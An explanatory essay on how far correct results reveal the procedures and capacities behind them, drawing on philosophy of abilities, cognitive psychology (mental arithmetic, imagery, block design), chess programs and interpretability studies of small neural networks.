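# What a successful result shows about the abilities of the system that produced it

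## What does it mean to say that a system can do something?

An ability is something that a person, an animal or a machine can do, such as swimming, finding food under snow, translating a letter or adding two numbers. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) usually use the word "capability" for the same thing. People mostly judge abilities by results. A teacher marks a page of sums, an examiner sits beside a learner driver, and a company puts several thousand questions to a language model (a program that produces text) and counts the correct answers. Philosophers and psychologists have long asked how much such results show about whoever or whatever produced them, and the question now comes up whenever someone tests an AI system.

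Suppose three pupils have to work out 36 + 59, and all three write 95. The first has seen the sum before and recalls the answer. The second sets the numbers in columns, adds 6 and 9 to get 15, writes the 5, carries the 1, and adds 3, 5 and 1 to get 9. The third starts from 59 and counts on, 60, 61, 62, until she has taken 36 steps. The pupils got the same result by three different procedures, where a procedure is the sequence of steps by which someone gets a result on a particular occasion. A teacher who sees only the answers can't tell which pupil used which procedure.

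People do reach the same answer by different procedures. *When is working memory important for arithmetic?* gives the example of 5 + 7, which a person may solve by remembering the answer, by counting on seven from five, or by splitting the sum into 5 + 5 and then 10 + 2. Counting and splitting require a person to hold an interim result in mind while working on the next step. Remembering doesn't, so getting the same answer can place quite different demands on memory. In *Non-adaptive strategy selection in adults with high mathematical anxiety*, psychologists gave each participant 48 additions of two-digit numbers and asked after every answer how the participant had solved the problem. They needed to ask because the answer alone didn't show which procedure the participant had used.

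Even a full account of the column method leaves out how a person carries out the step "6 and 9 make 15", and there is again more than one way to do it. According to earlier research described in *Decade effects in mental addition*, people are more likely to count than to recall when two digits add up to more than ten. Each step in a description of a procedure is therefore a smaller result, and one can ask how it was produced.

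### Searching and finding

Many ordinary verbs record a result and leave the method open. In *The Concept of Mind*, the philosopher Gilbert Ryle (1949) distinguished verbs for an activity, such as "treat", "hunt" and "travel", from verbs for an achievement, such as "heal", "find" and "arrive". He argued that finding is not a further activity alongside hunting. An achievement verb adds a fact about the world to what the person was doing. For a doctor to cure a patient, she must treat him and he must get well. For someone to find a thimble, there must be a thimble in the place she points to.

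We therefore talk about attempts and achievements in different ways. "Assiduously" can describe how a doctor treats a patient, but not how she cures him. She knows without checking that she is treating him, but she has to find out whether she has cured him. It also always makes sense to attribute an achievement partly or wholly to luck. A random jolt may repair a clock, and the first thrust of a spade may turn up treasure.

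Ryle's own target was verbs like "see" and "deduce", which he thought had tempted philosophers to invent hidden mental acts to go with them. But his distinction is just as useful for the word "can". Put "can" in front of an achievement verb and you get an outcome-based ability claim, a claim that a system can bring about a certain result. "This doctor can cure pneumonia" gives a family reason to expect a recovery. It gives them no information about which drug she uses, or whether she understands why the drug works. (It does imply that she does something. A patient who recovers without treatment has not been to a healer, only lucky.)

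Such a claim also needs a success condition, the rule that decides whether an outcome counts. If the claim is that a treatment can cure patients, the rule has to decide whether someone who relapses after a month counts as cured. Vetter points out in *Are Abilities Dispositions?* that an able pianist is one who plays well, and that one person can be better able to play than another. The success condition therefore also has to specify how good a performance must be.

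A success condition can cover some of the steps as well as the result. Ryle says that a mathematician has proved a theorem only if the theorem is true and follows from the premises, so the written argument counts as well as the conclusion. But this condition doesn't specify how she arrived at the argument. She may have tried things for months, thought of it suddenly, or copied it from an old notebook.

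### The ability, its exercise and its vehicle

A cure or a correct sum is finished at some point, but the ability to produce it lasts. As Vetter says of playing the piano or speaking French, the ability is there even when nobody is using it. This raises the question of what an ability is while it is not being used.

Another philosopher, Anthony Kenny, gives the clearest answer. In *Myths of the Mind and Myths of the Brain*, Kenny (2013) distinguishes an ability from its possessor, its exercise and what he calls its vehicle. In his example, a car has the ability to slow down when the driver touches the brake pedal, and it exercises that ability whenever it does so. The vehicle of the ability is the brake mechanism, the part that enables the car to slow down. Unlike the brakes, the ability has no weight or location.

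In the case of the sum, the possessor is the pupil, the ability is adding two-digit numbers, one exercise of it is her writing 95 on a Tuesday morning, and the vehicle is whatever in her enables her to add them. The vehicle can include both mechanisms and internal capacities. A mechanism is a set of physical or computational parts that interact to carry out a procedure, such as the wiring of a pocket calculator. An internal capacity is a lasting feature of a system's organisation that it uses to get results, such as a stored rule for carrying digits.

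One of the two errors Kenny warns of is identifying an ability with its exercise, as he thinks David Hume did when Hume called the distinction between a power and its exercise frivolous. If the two were the same, a parked car would have no ability to brake. In the philosophy of mind, this error becomes behaviourism, the attempt to equate having a mind with behaving in certain ways. Treating a test score as the ability itself, rather than as a record of some of its uses, is close to the same mistake. Some philosophers hold that one exercises an ability only when one succeeds, but Carter argues against them in *Exercising Abilities*. If Carter is right, one can exercise an ability and fail, so a list of successes is not a complete list of its exercises.

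People may also identify an ability with its vehicle, the mechanism behind it. Kenny gives the examples of Descartes, who equated the powers of bodies with their geometrical properties, and of people today who equate the mind with the brain. He considers this a category mistake, since a brain is a material object and a mind is a capacity. A car with disc brakes and a car with drum brakes can both slow down when the driver presses the pedal, but they could not have the same ability if an ability were identical to the mechanism behind it. Kenny (2010), in *Concepts, Brains, and Behaviour*, says that abilities are individuated by their possessors and their exercises, and does not include how the possessor works inside.

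A materialist could agree with Kenny that an ability is not a piece of matter and still hold that the right arrangement of matter is all a system needs to have one. *Abilities, Faculties, Powers, and Dispositions* (1989) warns against treating abilities as parts or ingredients of any kind, including immaterial ones. Kenny also asks whether every mental ability has a physical vehicle, and quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein, who thought it possible that nothing in the nervous system corresponds to remembering a man's name. Few would agree with Wittgenstein, and nobody would say the same of a calculator, because engineers put the vehicle in. But his example shows that we can say "she can remember his name" without taking a view on whether anything in her nervous system corresponds to the memory.

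Not everyone would say that a car has abilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abilities* (2010) uses the word only for the powers of agents to perform actions. On this usage, a glass is fragile but has no abilities, and speaking French is an ability but understanding French is not. Kenny's looser usage is more convenient for comparing people with machines, and it doesn't imply that a machine is an agent.

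### Can swim, and can swim now

Philosophers distinguish between the general ability to do something and the specific ability, which requires everything to be in place for doing it here and now. A strong swimmer in handcuffs can swim in the general sense, since she still knows how, but she lacks the specific ability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a trained tennis player who is miles from any court and has no racquet. She has the general ability to serve but is in no position to do so.

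There are two proposals about how general and specific abilities are related. The first is that a specific ability is a general ability plus an opportunity. The second is that specific abilities come first, and having a general ability means having the specific one across some range of circumstances. The second proposal is useful because it makes us ask which range. A player who can serve only on a good court with no wind still has a general ability when she is sitting at home, but it is a rather local one, to use the philosopher Simon Kittle's term. Similarly, "can add two-digit numbers" may mean on paper, in the head, or within five seconds, and a pupil may be able to do one of these but not another.

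The philosopher Kadri Vihvelin distinguishes between narrow and wide abilities. A system has a narrow ability because of its internal constitution alone, so an exact duplicate would have it too. A wide ability also depends on the system's surroundings. A pupil who needs pencil and paper to add seems to have only a wide ability to add.

### Competence and performance

Linguists and psychologists distinguish competence from performance. In *Aspects of the Theory of Syntax* (1965), Chomsky used "competence" for a speaker's knowledge of a language and "performance" for the actual use of the language in concrete situations. He needed the distinction because distraction, limited memory and similar factors fill recorded speech with false starts, slips and changes of plan. A linguist who took the record at face value would describe these lapses as part of the language.

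Psychologists have since applied the terms well beyond grammar. In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) defines competence as what a system knows, meaning the internal rules and states that explain what it can do, and performance as how it behaves when prompted to use that knowledge. His examples include babies, who drop their favourite toys as if they had no notion of gravity. In experiments, though, they stare longer at objects that float without support than at objects resting on a surface. Firestone concludes that the babies knew that things fall, and that something else, perhaps poor control of their hands, kept them from showing it.

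How does this differ from the swimmer in handcuffs? A general ability is still an ability to get results, over some range of circumstances. Competence concerns what is inside. The two can apparently come apart, as in the case of a retired ski instructor whose body is no longer up to the slopes but who still knows how to ski and can teach it. (Some philosophers reply that he would ski well enough in suitable circumstances, such as having his old knees back, and so keeps the ability in a sense. It is not obvious that this is more than a way of saving the word.)

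Competence also differs from a procedure. Chomsky stressed that a grammar, in his sense, describes what a speaker knows and leaves open how she produces or understands a sentence. The pupil who recalled 95 didn't need the column method, but she may know it perfectly well.

Chomsky held that people's dispositions to respond may be evidence about an underlying mental reality but cannot be the subject matter of linguistics. On an opposing view, which philosophers associate with Ryle, knowing how to do something is just having the ability to do it, and no separate know-how underlies that ability.

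### From successes to an ability, and from an ability to what is inside

A teacher who sees 95 on the page and concludes that the pupil "has learned carrying" has made two inferences, and either can be wrong even if the other is right.

A teacher who sees a pupil correctly add 36 and 59, and concludes that the pupil can add two-digit numbers, has inferred an ability from one success. There are 8,100 such sums, counting 36 + 59 and 59 + 36 separately, and she has seen one of them. If the pupil recalled the answer, he may have no idea what to do with 37 + 58. It is hard to say what would justify the teacher's conclusion, and the classical proposal, that someone can do a thing if they would do it on trying, has well-known counterexamples. Failures are no easier to interpret, since a pupil who knows the column method may forget the carried 1 on a hot afternoon and write 85.

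The teacher has also inferred an internal capacity, a rule for carrying, from the ability. But the pupil who adds by counting has no such rule. She can certainly add two-digit numbers, since she will get all 8,100 sums right if given time. It would have been safe to infer that she has *some* internal organisation that enables her to get these results, but that conclusion is uninformative. The interesting conclusions name a particular capacity, and the ability alone does not show which one she has. Firestone makes the corresponding point about people and machines, which may perform alike for different underlying reasons, or perform differently although their competence is similar.

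These inferences are easy to confuse because the same words can express both conclusions. The pupil who recalled the answer added 36 and 59 if "adding" means giving the sum, but not if it means working it out. Two people could disagree about whether the pupil added the numbers while agreeing on every fact about the pupil. The same is true of a language model that answers 95.

"Add", "reason" and "plan" are words for activities by Ryle's adverb test, since one can add carefully, reason slowly and plan methodically. But people usually test for these activities by looking at results, and then use the verb to describe the results. They say that a program that produces workable travel itineraries "can plan a trip", and that a program that solves logic puzzles "can reason". One way to find out what a speaker means is to ask whether she would take the verb back on learning that the program had looked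 the answer up. If she would, she was using it to describe how the program worked.

Anthropic has asked whether its language model Claude, which writes one word at a time, ever plans ahead, and whether the reasoning Claude writes out represents the steps it actually took to reach the answer. Both questions are about how Claude works. One person may say that a model can plan because its itineraries work, while another denies it because they think the model never looks past the next word. They may both be right if they mean different things by "plan". If they both mean looking ahead, they disagree about what happens inside the model, and another good itinerary will probably not settle it.

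## Why does a correct result leave the procedure open?

Another good itinerary would not settle that disagreement, for two reasons. A tester sees only some of the answers a system would give, so she has to infer the rest. Even if she saw every answer, several procedures could have produced exactly those answers, as with the pupils who added in columns and by counting.

### From test results to a function

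In mathematics, a function assigns one output to each possible input, but it doesn't specify how to find that output.

A box has ten switches and a lamp that should light when six or more switches are up. Each switch is up or down, so there are 2^10 = 1,024 possible settings. An inspector tries 1,000 of them, and the lamp is right every time. The lamp could be on or off for each of the remaining 24 settings, so 2^24 = 16,777,216 different functions fit everything she has seen. Only one of them is the intended function, while 24 are wrong on a single setting and 2,704,156 are wrong on exactly twelve.

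After 1,000 correct answers, counting the remaining functions gives no reason to expect the next answer to be correct. For any untested setting, exactly half of the remaining functions (8,388,608) light the lamp and half don't, the same split as before the inspector began. If all the functions had been equally likely at the start, she would have learned nothing about the 1,001st setting from the first 1,000.

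People are often right to generalise from tests, and one justification is random sampling. Suppose the inspector chose her 1,000 settings at random. A box that was wrong on exactly one setting would pass only if that setting was among the 24 she left out, a chance of 24 in 1,024, or 2.3%. With two wrong settings, the chance of passing falls to about 1 in 1,900. She still can't rule out any of the 16,777,216 functions by logic, but a faulty box would rarely have passed her test, whatever was inside it.

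Most tests cover a much smaller share of the possible questions, so random sampling supports a weaker conclusion. A pupil who gets every two-digit sum right except the 81 that come to exactly 100 has about an 82% chance of a perfect score on 20 sums drawn at random, because those 81 are only 1% of the 8,100 possible sums. A perfect score on 1,000 random questions is better evidence, because someone with an error rate of 0.3% or more would manage it less than 5% of the time. But the tester still doesn't know which questions any remaining errors would fall on, and they may all be of one kind. She also hasn't learned anything about three-digit sums, since none were in the draw.

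The other common justification is simplicity. "Light the lamp when six or more switches are up" takes one line to write down. Most of the functions that fit the inspector's results amount to that rule plus a list of arbitrary exceptions, and it is hard to see why anyone would build such a box. This is an assumption about where the box came from, and it can be false, since a loose wire may affect a single setting. Simplicity also doesn't always pick out one function. If the inspector had skipped the eleven settings with nine or more switches up, her results would also fit a box with an overload cut-out, whose lamp lights for six, seven or eight switches and goes off for nine or ten. That rule is nearly as simple as the intended one.

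Neither assumption is about how the box works. The inspector's results support the claim that the lamp is nearly always right equally well whether the box contains an electronic counter, a set of weights on a balance or a stored list of 1,024 answers.

### From a function to a procedure

Even if the inspector has tried every setting, or someone has told her which function the box computes, she still doesn't know which procedure it uses. Sorting is a good example because computer scientists have worked out exactly how the procedures differ.

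Someone has 1,000 numbered cards to put in order. She could use insertion sort, taking the cards one at a time and comparing each with the sorted cards in turn until she finds its place. On average, she compares a new card with about half of the sorted ones, which takes about 250,000 comparisons in total. She could instead use merge sort, splitting the pile in half, then splitting each half, and so on until every pile is a single card. She then merges the piles in pairs, each time comparing the two top cards and taking the lower one. This takes ten rounds of merging and at most 8,977 comparisons.

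Both methods produce the same sorted pile from any starting order. Methods that give the same output for every possible input are called behaviourally equivalent. The statement "This person can sort 1,000 cards" is true whichever method the person uses, and you cannot tell from a sorted pile, however large, which one it was.

In *Vision* (1982), the neuroscientist David Marr distinguished three levels of description, which Whittington and Dorrell call the most famous in neuroscience (*How much neuroscience does a neuroscientist need to know?*, 2026). The computational level describes what a system computes, such as putting cards in order, and why. The algorithmic level describes the procedure, meaning the steps the system follows. Whittington and Dorrell define an algorithm as a set of steps for solving a problem by manipulating data in a particular format. The format matters, since the column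 method for 36 + 59 doesn't work on XXXVI + LIX. The implementation level describes the mechanism, meaning the physical parts that carry out the steps.

The answer at one level can often change while the answer at the level above stays the same. A laptop and a person sorting cards can both use merge sort. Edelman lists a silicon chip, neural tissue, clockwork and a chemical network as things that can carry out the same computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind* describes the most general case, a machine that Alan Turing proved possible in 1936. Given a coded description of any other Turing machine, it replicates that machine's behaviour.

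The levels aren't fully independent, though. Whittington and Dorrell distinguish physical details that constrain the choice of algorithm from those that only support whichever algorithm is running. A computer's silicon must be treated correctly for the computer to work, but the treatment doesn't make one program more suitable than another. Limited memory does constrain the choice, because merge sort in its usual form needs spare room for a good part of the list, while insertion sort needs room for one extra card. Someone who knew that a sorter had no spare room could therefore rule out ordinary merge sort without watching the sorter work.

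### Machines with memory

The lamp box responds only to the current setting of its switches. Many systems also respond to what happened earlier, and the mathematician Edward Moore studied these in *Gedanken-experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). A sequential machine has a finite number of internal states. Its current state determines its output, and its current state and next input together determine its next state. The experimenter can't open the machine, but she can feed in inputs and record outputs, choosing each input based on earlier outputs. She may also have several copies of the machine.

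Moore proved that no such experiment can identify a completely unknown machine. For any machine and any experiment, there is another machine that would give the same results in that experiment but behave differently in a longer one. This is because every experiment stops after some number of steps, say 1,000. Suppose one lamp has a single button that switches it on and off. A second lamp could have enough extra states to count the presses, work like the first lamp for 1,000 presses, and then stay off permanently. Someone who pressed each button 1,000 times would see no difference. Extra copies of the lamp don't help, because the experimenter presses each of them only a finite number of times.

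It helps to know how many states a machine can have. If two machines have at most *n* states each and start from known states, any difference in their behaviour will show up within 2*n* − 1 steps on some sequence of inputs. For a lamp with one button and at most ten states, 19 presses are enough to determine how it will respond to every later press. This conclusion depends on the limit of ten states, which the experimenter can't learn from the presses.

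Even so, she learns from the 19 presses only how the lamp will behave. An on-off lamp needs just two states, but an engineer could build one that cycles through four: on, off, on, off. No series of presses, however long, would distinguish it from the two-state lamp. Moore treated such machines as indistinguishable and showed that, if a machine can get from any of its states to any other, there is a single smallest machine with its behaviour. An experimenter might discover what that smallest machine is, but the presses alone would give her no reason to think it was the one in front of her. *Same behavior, different mechanism* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that the same is true of some neural networks by constructing pairs for which input-output trials carry no evidence about the mechanism.

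### Anderson on pictures in the mind

Psychologists ran into this problem in the 1970s when they disagreed about mental imagery. Everyone agreed that people can picture a letter or a living room. Some psychologists, such as Allan Paivio and Stephen Kosslyn, thought that the mind holds visual information in a spatial format of its own. Others thought that it holds both visual and verbal information as propositions, which are abstract statements that are true or false. Anderson (1978), who had been on the propositional side, argued in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery* that behavioural data could not decide between the two views.

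Anderson starts from the point that nobody can test a claim about a representation by itself. He credits this point to another psychologist, Zenon Pylyshyn, who drew a different conclusion from it. The claim that the mind stores pictures makes virtually no predictions without an account of what the mind does with them. An experiment therefore always tests a representation together with the processes that use it.

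His general model has three kinds of process. Encoding (E) turns a stimulus into an internal representation, transformation (T) turns one representation into another, and decoding (D) turns a representation into a response. An experimenter can observe the stimuli, the responses and when they occur, but nothing in between.

Now take a rival theory with a different kind of representation. Suppose there is a translation, *f*, which pairs each representation in the original theory with its own counterpart in the rival theory, and suppose that one can also compute the translation in reverse, *f*⁻¹. The rival must not lose any distinctions that the original makes. If it stored "b" and "d" in the same way, for instance, it couldn't imitate a theory that kept them apart. Given such a translation, one can always construct processes for the rival:

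T* = *f* ∘ T ∘ *f*⁻¹ and D* = D ∘ *f*⁻¹

The sign ∘ means "applied after", so each formula reads from right to left. T* translates the rival's representation back into the original format, applies the original step, and translates the result forward again. D* translates back and then responds as the original would. If T turns *x* into *y*, then T* turns *f*(*x*) into *f*(*y*). The steps of the two theories therefore match, and both theories predict the same response to every stimulus.

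Anderson says that his formula guarantees only that suitable processes exist, and that there are usually simpler ones. He is answering the objection that the propositional theory seems to work only by turning its statements back into pictures, which can look like cheating. His example is an experiment in which Lynn Cooper and Roger Shepard showed people a tilted letter and asked whether it was normal or a mirror image. In Anderson's picture model, the letter is a grid of ones and zeros. The model turns the grid by a small angle at each step until the letter is upright, then compares it with a stored grid.

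In his propositional model, the letter R is a list of statements about its line segments, their lengths and the angles between them. Some of the statements give the direction of each important point relative to the letter's axis, and only those directions change when the letter turns. The model can therefore rotate the letter without a grid, by changing a few numbers slightly at each step. In both models, a tilt of 120 degrees takes twice as many steps as a tilt of 60 degrees, so both produce the same answers and predict the same reaction times.

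Anderson argues that assuming small, slow changes in a number is no more arbitrary than assuming small, slow turns of a picture. This responds to the possible objection that the picture theory predicted gradual rotation, whereas Anderson had to adjust the propositional theory to fit. The argument seems right, at least on this point, because a computer can turn a grid through 120 degrees in a single step. The gradual rotation therefore comes from an assumption about the process in both models.

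### Timing, resources and independent evidence

Anderson's proof is weaker on timing than on answers. The version of T* that the proof guarantees has to perform two translations as well as the original step, all in the time the original step takes. Anderson assumes that the rival system is fast enough. He concedes that better knowledge of the brain might rule this out, but says that psychologists didn't have that knowledge.

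The card sorters show why this assumption matters. At the same speed per comparison, insertion sort takes about 28 times as long as merge sort on 1,000 cards, so timing them would easily tell them apart. But if the speeds are unknown, a machine that uses insertion sort may finish in the same time as one that uses merge sort because it compares cards about 28 times faster.

Pylyshyn replied that theorists may not choose such speeds freely. They have to specify which operations are basic, meaning that the mind's fixed architecture provides them, and psychologists have to find independent evidence for those operations. Under a test he proposed, a supposedly basic operation isn't part of the fixed architecture if the way people carry it out changes with what they believe or want. Once the basic operations and their speeds are settled, two theories that predict all the same answers may well predict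 different times for reaching them.

*Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* states that evidence favouring one of two programs with the same behaviour must bear indirectly on the states between input and output. It reports that Pylyshyn thought the main evidence of this kind was "relative complexity evidence", which concerns how demanding one input is compared with another. For the sorters, this means trying a longer list. With 2,000 cards, insertion sort needs about four times as many comparisons as with 1,000, while the maximum for merge sort rises from 8,977 to 19,953, a little over twice as many. The inspector can look for this difference without knowing how fast either machine compares two cards, as long as each machine's speed stays the same.

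Someone could still suppose that the machine using insertion sort speeds up whenever the list gets longer. Anderson's theorem always allows some assumption of this kind. He discusses, for example, experiments suggesting that people match complex shapes as quickly as simple ones but take longer over complex verbal material. A theory that represents everything in one propositional format could explain this by supposing that the mind holds back some of its processing power when it deals with words. Anderson calls that assumption outrageously inefficient and says that a theory that needed many such assumptions would lose its plausibility.

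Anderson therefore thought that parsimony and efficiency might show whether the mind uses one format or several, though not what the formats are. One format is more parsimonious, because a single set of laws would cover both words and pictures, but three seemed more efficient. His example is the programming language INTERLISP. An earlier version had only lists, and its developers added arrays and strings because lists can hold the same information but make some operations far slower.

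In some cases, time limits rule out a procedure. One could sort cards by trying every possible order until one was right, and the sorted pile would look the same as one sorted any other way. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science puts the number of milliseconds since the beginning of the universe at around 4.5 × 10^20. Twenty-two cards have more possible orders than that. If a machine sorts 1,000 cards in a morning, we can tell without inspecting it that it isn't trying every order.

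Hayes-Roth (1978), in *Distinguishing theories of representation*, rejected more of Anderson's argument and denied that the theorem supports his conclusions at all. Anderson needs a reversible function *f* that translates between corresponding states of the two theories, and Hayes-Roth counted the belief in such a function among Anderson's fallacies. The function clearly exists for grids of ones and zeros, since one can describe a grid cell by cell, but it is less clear that one exists for images that vary continuously. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that for any shape there is another that differs from it by as little as one likes, which isn't true of the strings of symbols that a Turing machine works on. Anderson's answer to this problem was that a system can respond only to differences above a certain size, so even a continuous process carries a finite amount of information.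 If so, a list of statements could represent the image, but it might have to be very long, which would raise the question of timing again.

Hayes-Roth also denied that a propositional model deserves equal belief just because it can account for data that support an image model. This objection seems stronger, and it doesn't depend on the mathematics. Anderson showed that a rival theory exists, but that doesn't establish how probable the theory is.

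### Why the possible procedures are not equally likely

It would be a mistake to assume that all the procedures that could produce a correct result are equally likely, because whatever produced the system probably favoured some over others. Many kinds of artificial neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on adjustable connections between simple units called neurons) can approximate any function, so in principle they could solve a task in many ways. Whittington and Dorrell report that trained networks nonetheless don't learn just any solution, and often come to resemble recordings from brains. They attribute this to a built-in bias towards simplicity, which they say researchers understand poorly.

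Whittington and Dorrell discuss a small example that other researchers devised. A network has to divide four points, each with three coordinates, into two classes. In the first two coordinates, the points are the corners of a square, with each class on opposite corners, so no straight line separates the classes. The third coordinate does separate them. When the distance between the classes in that coordinate was large, the trained networks relied on it and represented the four points with two neurons. When it was small, they used a separate neuron for each point. Both solutions classify the four points correctly. The researchers who devised the task explained the choice by how quickly a network learns each solution, whereas Whittington and Dorrell show that the energy each solution requires gives the same result. On either account, someone who knew the distance could predict the procedure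 before looking inside the network.

This is a tiny network on an artificial task, and Whittington and Dorrell say their wider thesis about brains is far from substantiated. But one such case is enough to show that several procedures can all fit a result without being equally likely.

Anderson's argument concerns only behavioural data, which leaves open the possibility that other evidence could separate the rival theories. Anderson thought that if researchers opened a brain and saw a grid on its surface that matched the object the person was picturing, it would be unreasonable to keep doubting that the brain stored a picture. The physiological evidence of his day was much less direct. Researchers had found, for example, that the right half of the brain is better at spatial tasks and the left half at verbal ones, but Anderson pointed out that both halves might store the same kind of proposition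 and differ only in the procedures they apply to it.

He didn't conclude that psychologists should stop building models. A model that has behavioural equivalents can still be wrong about behaviour, and an experiment that refutes it refutes all its equivalents too. In 1978, he thought no existing model came close to accounting for what was already known about imagery.

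## Do people and machines really reach the same results in different ways?

Anderson showed that, in theory, different procedures can produce the same behaviour. To find out whether people and machines actually use different procedures, researchers have had to watch people work, time them, question them or look inside machines. Over almost ninety years, they have found different procedures producing the same result in children, hospital patients, chess programs and neural networks.

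### Process and achievement

In "Process and Achievement," a 1937 paper in the *Harvard Educational Review*, the developmental psychologist Heinz Werner objected to measuring children's mental growth by counting their successes, because two children can reach the same achievement by processes that belong to different stages of development. By an achievement he meant the end result that a test records, such as a finished puzzle. By a process he meant the mental activity that leads to it.

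A score can therefore be a poor guide to progress. A pupil who adds by counting might get nearly everything right. When she switches to the column method, she might forget to carry for a few weeks and her marks might fall, although most teachers would say she has moved forward. More than fifty years later, Glick (1992), in *Werner's Relevance for Contemporary Developmental Psychology*, still saw tensions between Werner's theory and how developmental psychologists worked.

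Edith Kaplan, who had studied under Werner, applied his distinction to patients with brain damage. In her "process approach" to neuropsychological testing, the examiner records how a patient goes about a task as well as whether she succeeds. One of the tasks is Block Design, from a widely used intelligence test. The patient has to arrange four or nine identical cubes to match a printed pattern before time runs out. Each cube has some red faces, some white, and some divided diagonally into red and white. Under the usual rules, she earns points only for a correct pattern.

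Suppose two patients fail the same nine-block pattern. One builds a three-by-three square but turns two diagonal blocks the wrong way. The other gets several details right, but his blocks don't form a square. Both score zero, so the score doesn't record how their errors differ. Kaplan observed that patients with damage to the left half of the brain tend to keep the outline and get the details wrong, while those with damage to the right half tend to lose the outline.

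The two finished patterns in this example differ, so a photograph of them would be enough to tell the patients apart, but it wouldn't help if both had succeeded. One patient may lay the blocks row by row, while another tries them one at a time, breaks up the square and repairs it just before the time limit. Both finish with the same pattern and the same number of points. An examiner who follows Kaplan's approach records how each patient reached the result by sketching each arrangement as the patient makes it.

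This is clinical observation, and the link between errors and sides of the brain is a tendency with many exceptions. The sketches also show only what the patient did with her hands, not how she decided that a block was in the right place.

### One child, several strategies

Even a single child may add in more than one way. In 1972, the psychologists Guy Groen and John Parkman reported that how long first-graders took to add two numbers depended mainly on the smaller one. The children took about as long on 8 + 2 as on 5 + 2, and longer on 5 + 4. The natural explanation was that they counted up from the larger number by the smaller one, which psychologists call the min strategy (short for "minimum").

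Robert Siegler tested this explanation in a study published in 1987. He timed kindergartners, first-graders and second-graders as they solved addition problems, and asked them after each one how they had got the answer. When he averaged the times over all the answers, they depended on the smaller number, as Groen and Parkman had found. But the children said they had used the min strategy on only about a third of the problems. On the rest, they had recalled the answer, counted out both numbers starting from one, turned the problem into an easier one, or guessed. Almost every child used at least two of these strategies, and most used three or more.

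Children might be wrong about how they add, so Siegler sorted the times according to the strategy each child reported, and found that the reports and the times supported each other. When children reported the min strategy, the smaller number predicted their times even better than it had in the averages. When they reported something else, it predicted their times poorly.

Timing can help distinguish procedures, as it does with the card sorters, but it can also mislead. In Siegler's study, the average time fitted the min strategy well, even though the children hadn't used it on most of the problems.

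Siegler and Jeff Shrager also gave four- and five-year-olds the same addition problems on two different days. About a third of the time, a child used a different strategy on the second day. Learning can't fully explain this, because some children switched from a more advanced strategy to a less advanced one. Children tended to recall the answers to easy problems and to count when the problem was harder, which is sensible because recall is quick but only reliable for sums they know well.

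A child may therefore have no single way of adding. She can add 5 and 4 correctly on both Monday and Tuesday but use a different procedure each day. To learn which procedure produced a particular 9, a teacher has to find out what the child did on that occasion.

### Chess with and without search

In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, the philosopher and computer scientist Douglas Hofstadter predicted that any program able to beat anyone at chess would also be generally intelligent. It might turn down a game, he thought, because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

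In May 1997, IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ to 2½ in a six-game match. It could only play chess. Deep Blue worked mainly by search. From the current position, it generated its possible moves, the opponent's possible replies, its own replies to those, and so on. It scored the position at the end of each line using about 8,000 features, such as the safety of the king. It then worked backwards from these scores to choose its move, assuming that each side would play the move best for itself.

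A chess computer can choose a move by working backwards from the positions the move could lead to. Suppose move A allows two replies, worth +3 and −5 to the computer, and move B allows two replies, worth +1 and 0. The opponent would answer A with the reply worth −5 and B with the reply worth 0, so the computer should play B, even though A could lead to the best of the four positions. Deep Blue searched between 100 and 200 million positions per second this way.

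Strong human players can't search through anywhere near as many positions as Deep Blue did. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud while they chose a move, and found that they seriously considered only a few moves and looked at perhaps several dozen positions. They knew from experience which moves deserved attention. Kasparov and Deep Blue were about equally good at winning chess games, but they chose their moves in very different ways.

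Hofstadter accepted this. When Deep Blue won its first game against Kasparov, in 1996, he told a reporter that he used to think chess required thought and now realised it didn't. He added that Kasparov was still a deep thinker, and that a machine could bypass deep thinking in chess just as one can fly without flapping wings. His original mistake was to infer from human players what abilities a machine would need to win. The mistake is easy to understand, because everyone who had played brilliant chess until then was a person, and people who can play chess can also talk about poetry.

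In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind led by Anian Ruoss described a neural network that plays chess without search, though one could once have concluded that machines play by search and people by judgement. They trained it on ten million games, using evaluations from Stockfish, a strong chess program that searches. For each position, the network estimates the chance of winning after each legal move, and a simple rule picks the move with the highest estimate. No part of the program tries out moves and examines the replies. In fast games against people on the website Lichess, the network achieved a rating of 2895, which is a grandmaster's level.

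Search still played a part in this success, because Stockfish used it to produce the evaluations from which the network learned. A network can also learn to look ahead without a separate search program. In 2024, Erik Jenner and colleagues studied the network inside another chess program, Leela Chess Zero. In positions chosen because they had one clearly best line of play, the researchers could read the best move two turns ahead from the network's internal state with 92% accuracy. When they interfered with the parts of the network that represented the squares of later moves, it got worse at choosing the next move. "Plays without search" therefore describes the code that people wrote, and a network described that way may still have learned to look ahead.

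### The clock and the pizza

A strong chess network is too complicated for anyone to write out its whole procedure. Researchers have come much closer to doing so for networks that learn modular addition, which works like adding hours on a clock. If a meeting starts at 10 and lasts 3 hours, it ends at 1, so 10 + 3 = 1 "modulo 12". The numbers run from 0 to 11 and then return to 0, which takes the place of 12.

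Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained small networks to add modulo 59. They found that some of the networks used a procedure that Neel Nanda and colleagues had discovered earlier, while others used one that nobody had described before. They named the first procedure the clock and the second the pizza. Both are easier to follow with 12 numbers than with 59.

The clock procedure turns numbers into angles. With 12 numbers, each step round the face is 30 degrees, so 10 is at 300 degrees and 3 is at 90. Adding the angles gives 390 degrees, which is a full turn plus 30, and the number at 30 degrees is 1.

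A network has no protractor, so it works with coordinates. It stores the number at angle *x* as the pair (cos *x*, sin *x*), which gives its height above the centre of the face and its distance to the right. A formula from school trigonometry then gives the height of the sum:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

There is a similar formula for the distance to the right. Finally, the network scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the sum, and picks the answer with the highest score. The right answer scores 1, its neighbours score 0.87, and the number on the opposite side scores −1. The crucial operation is the multiplication in the formula of one number's coordinates by the other's.

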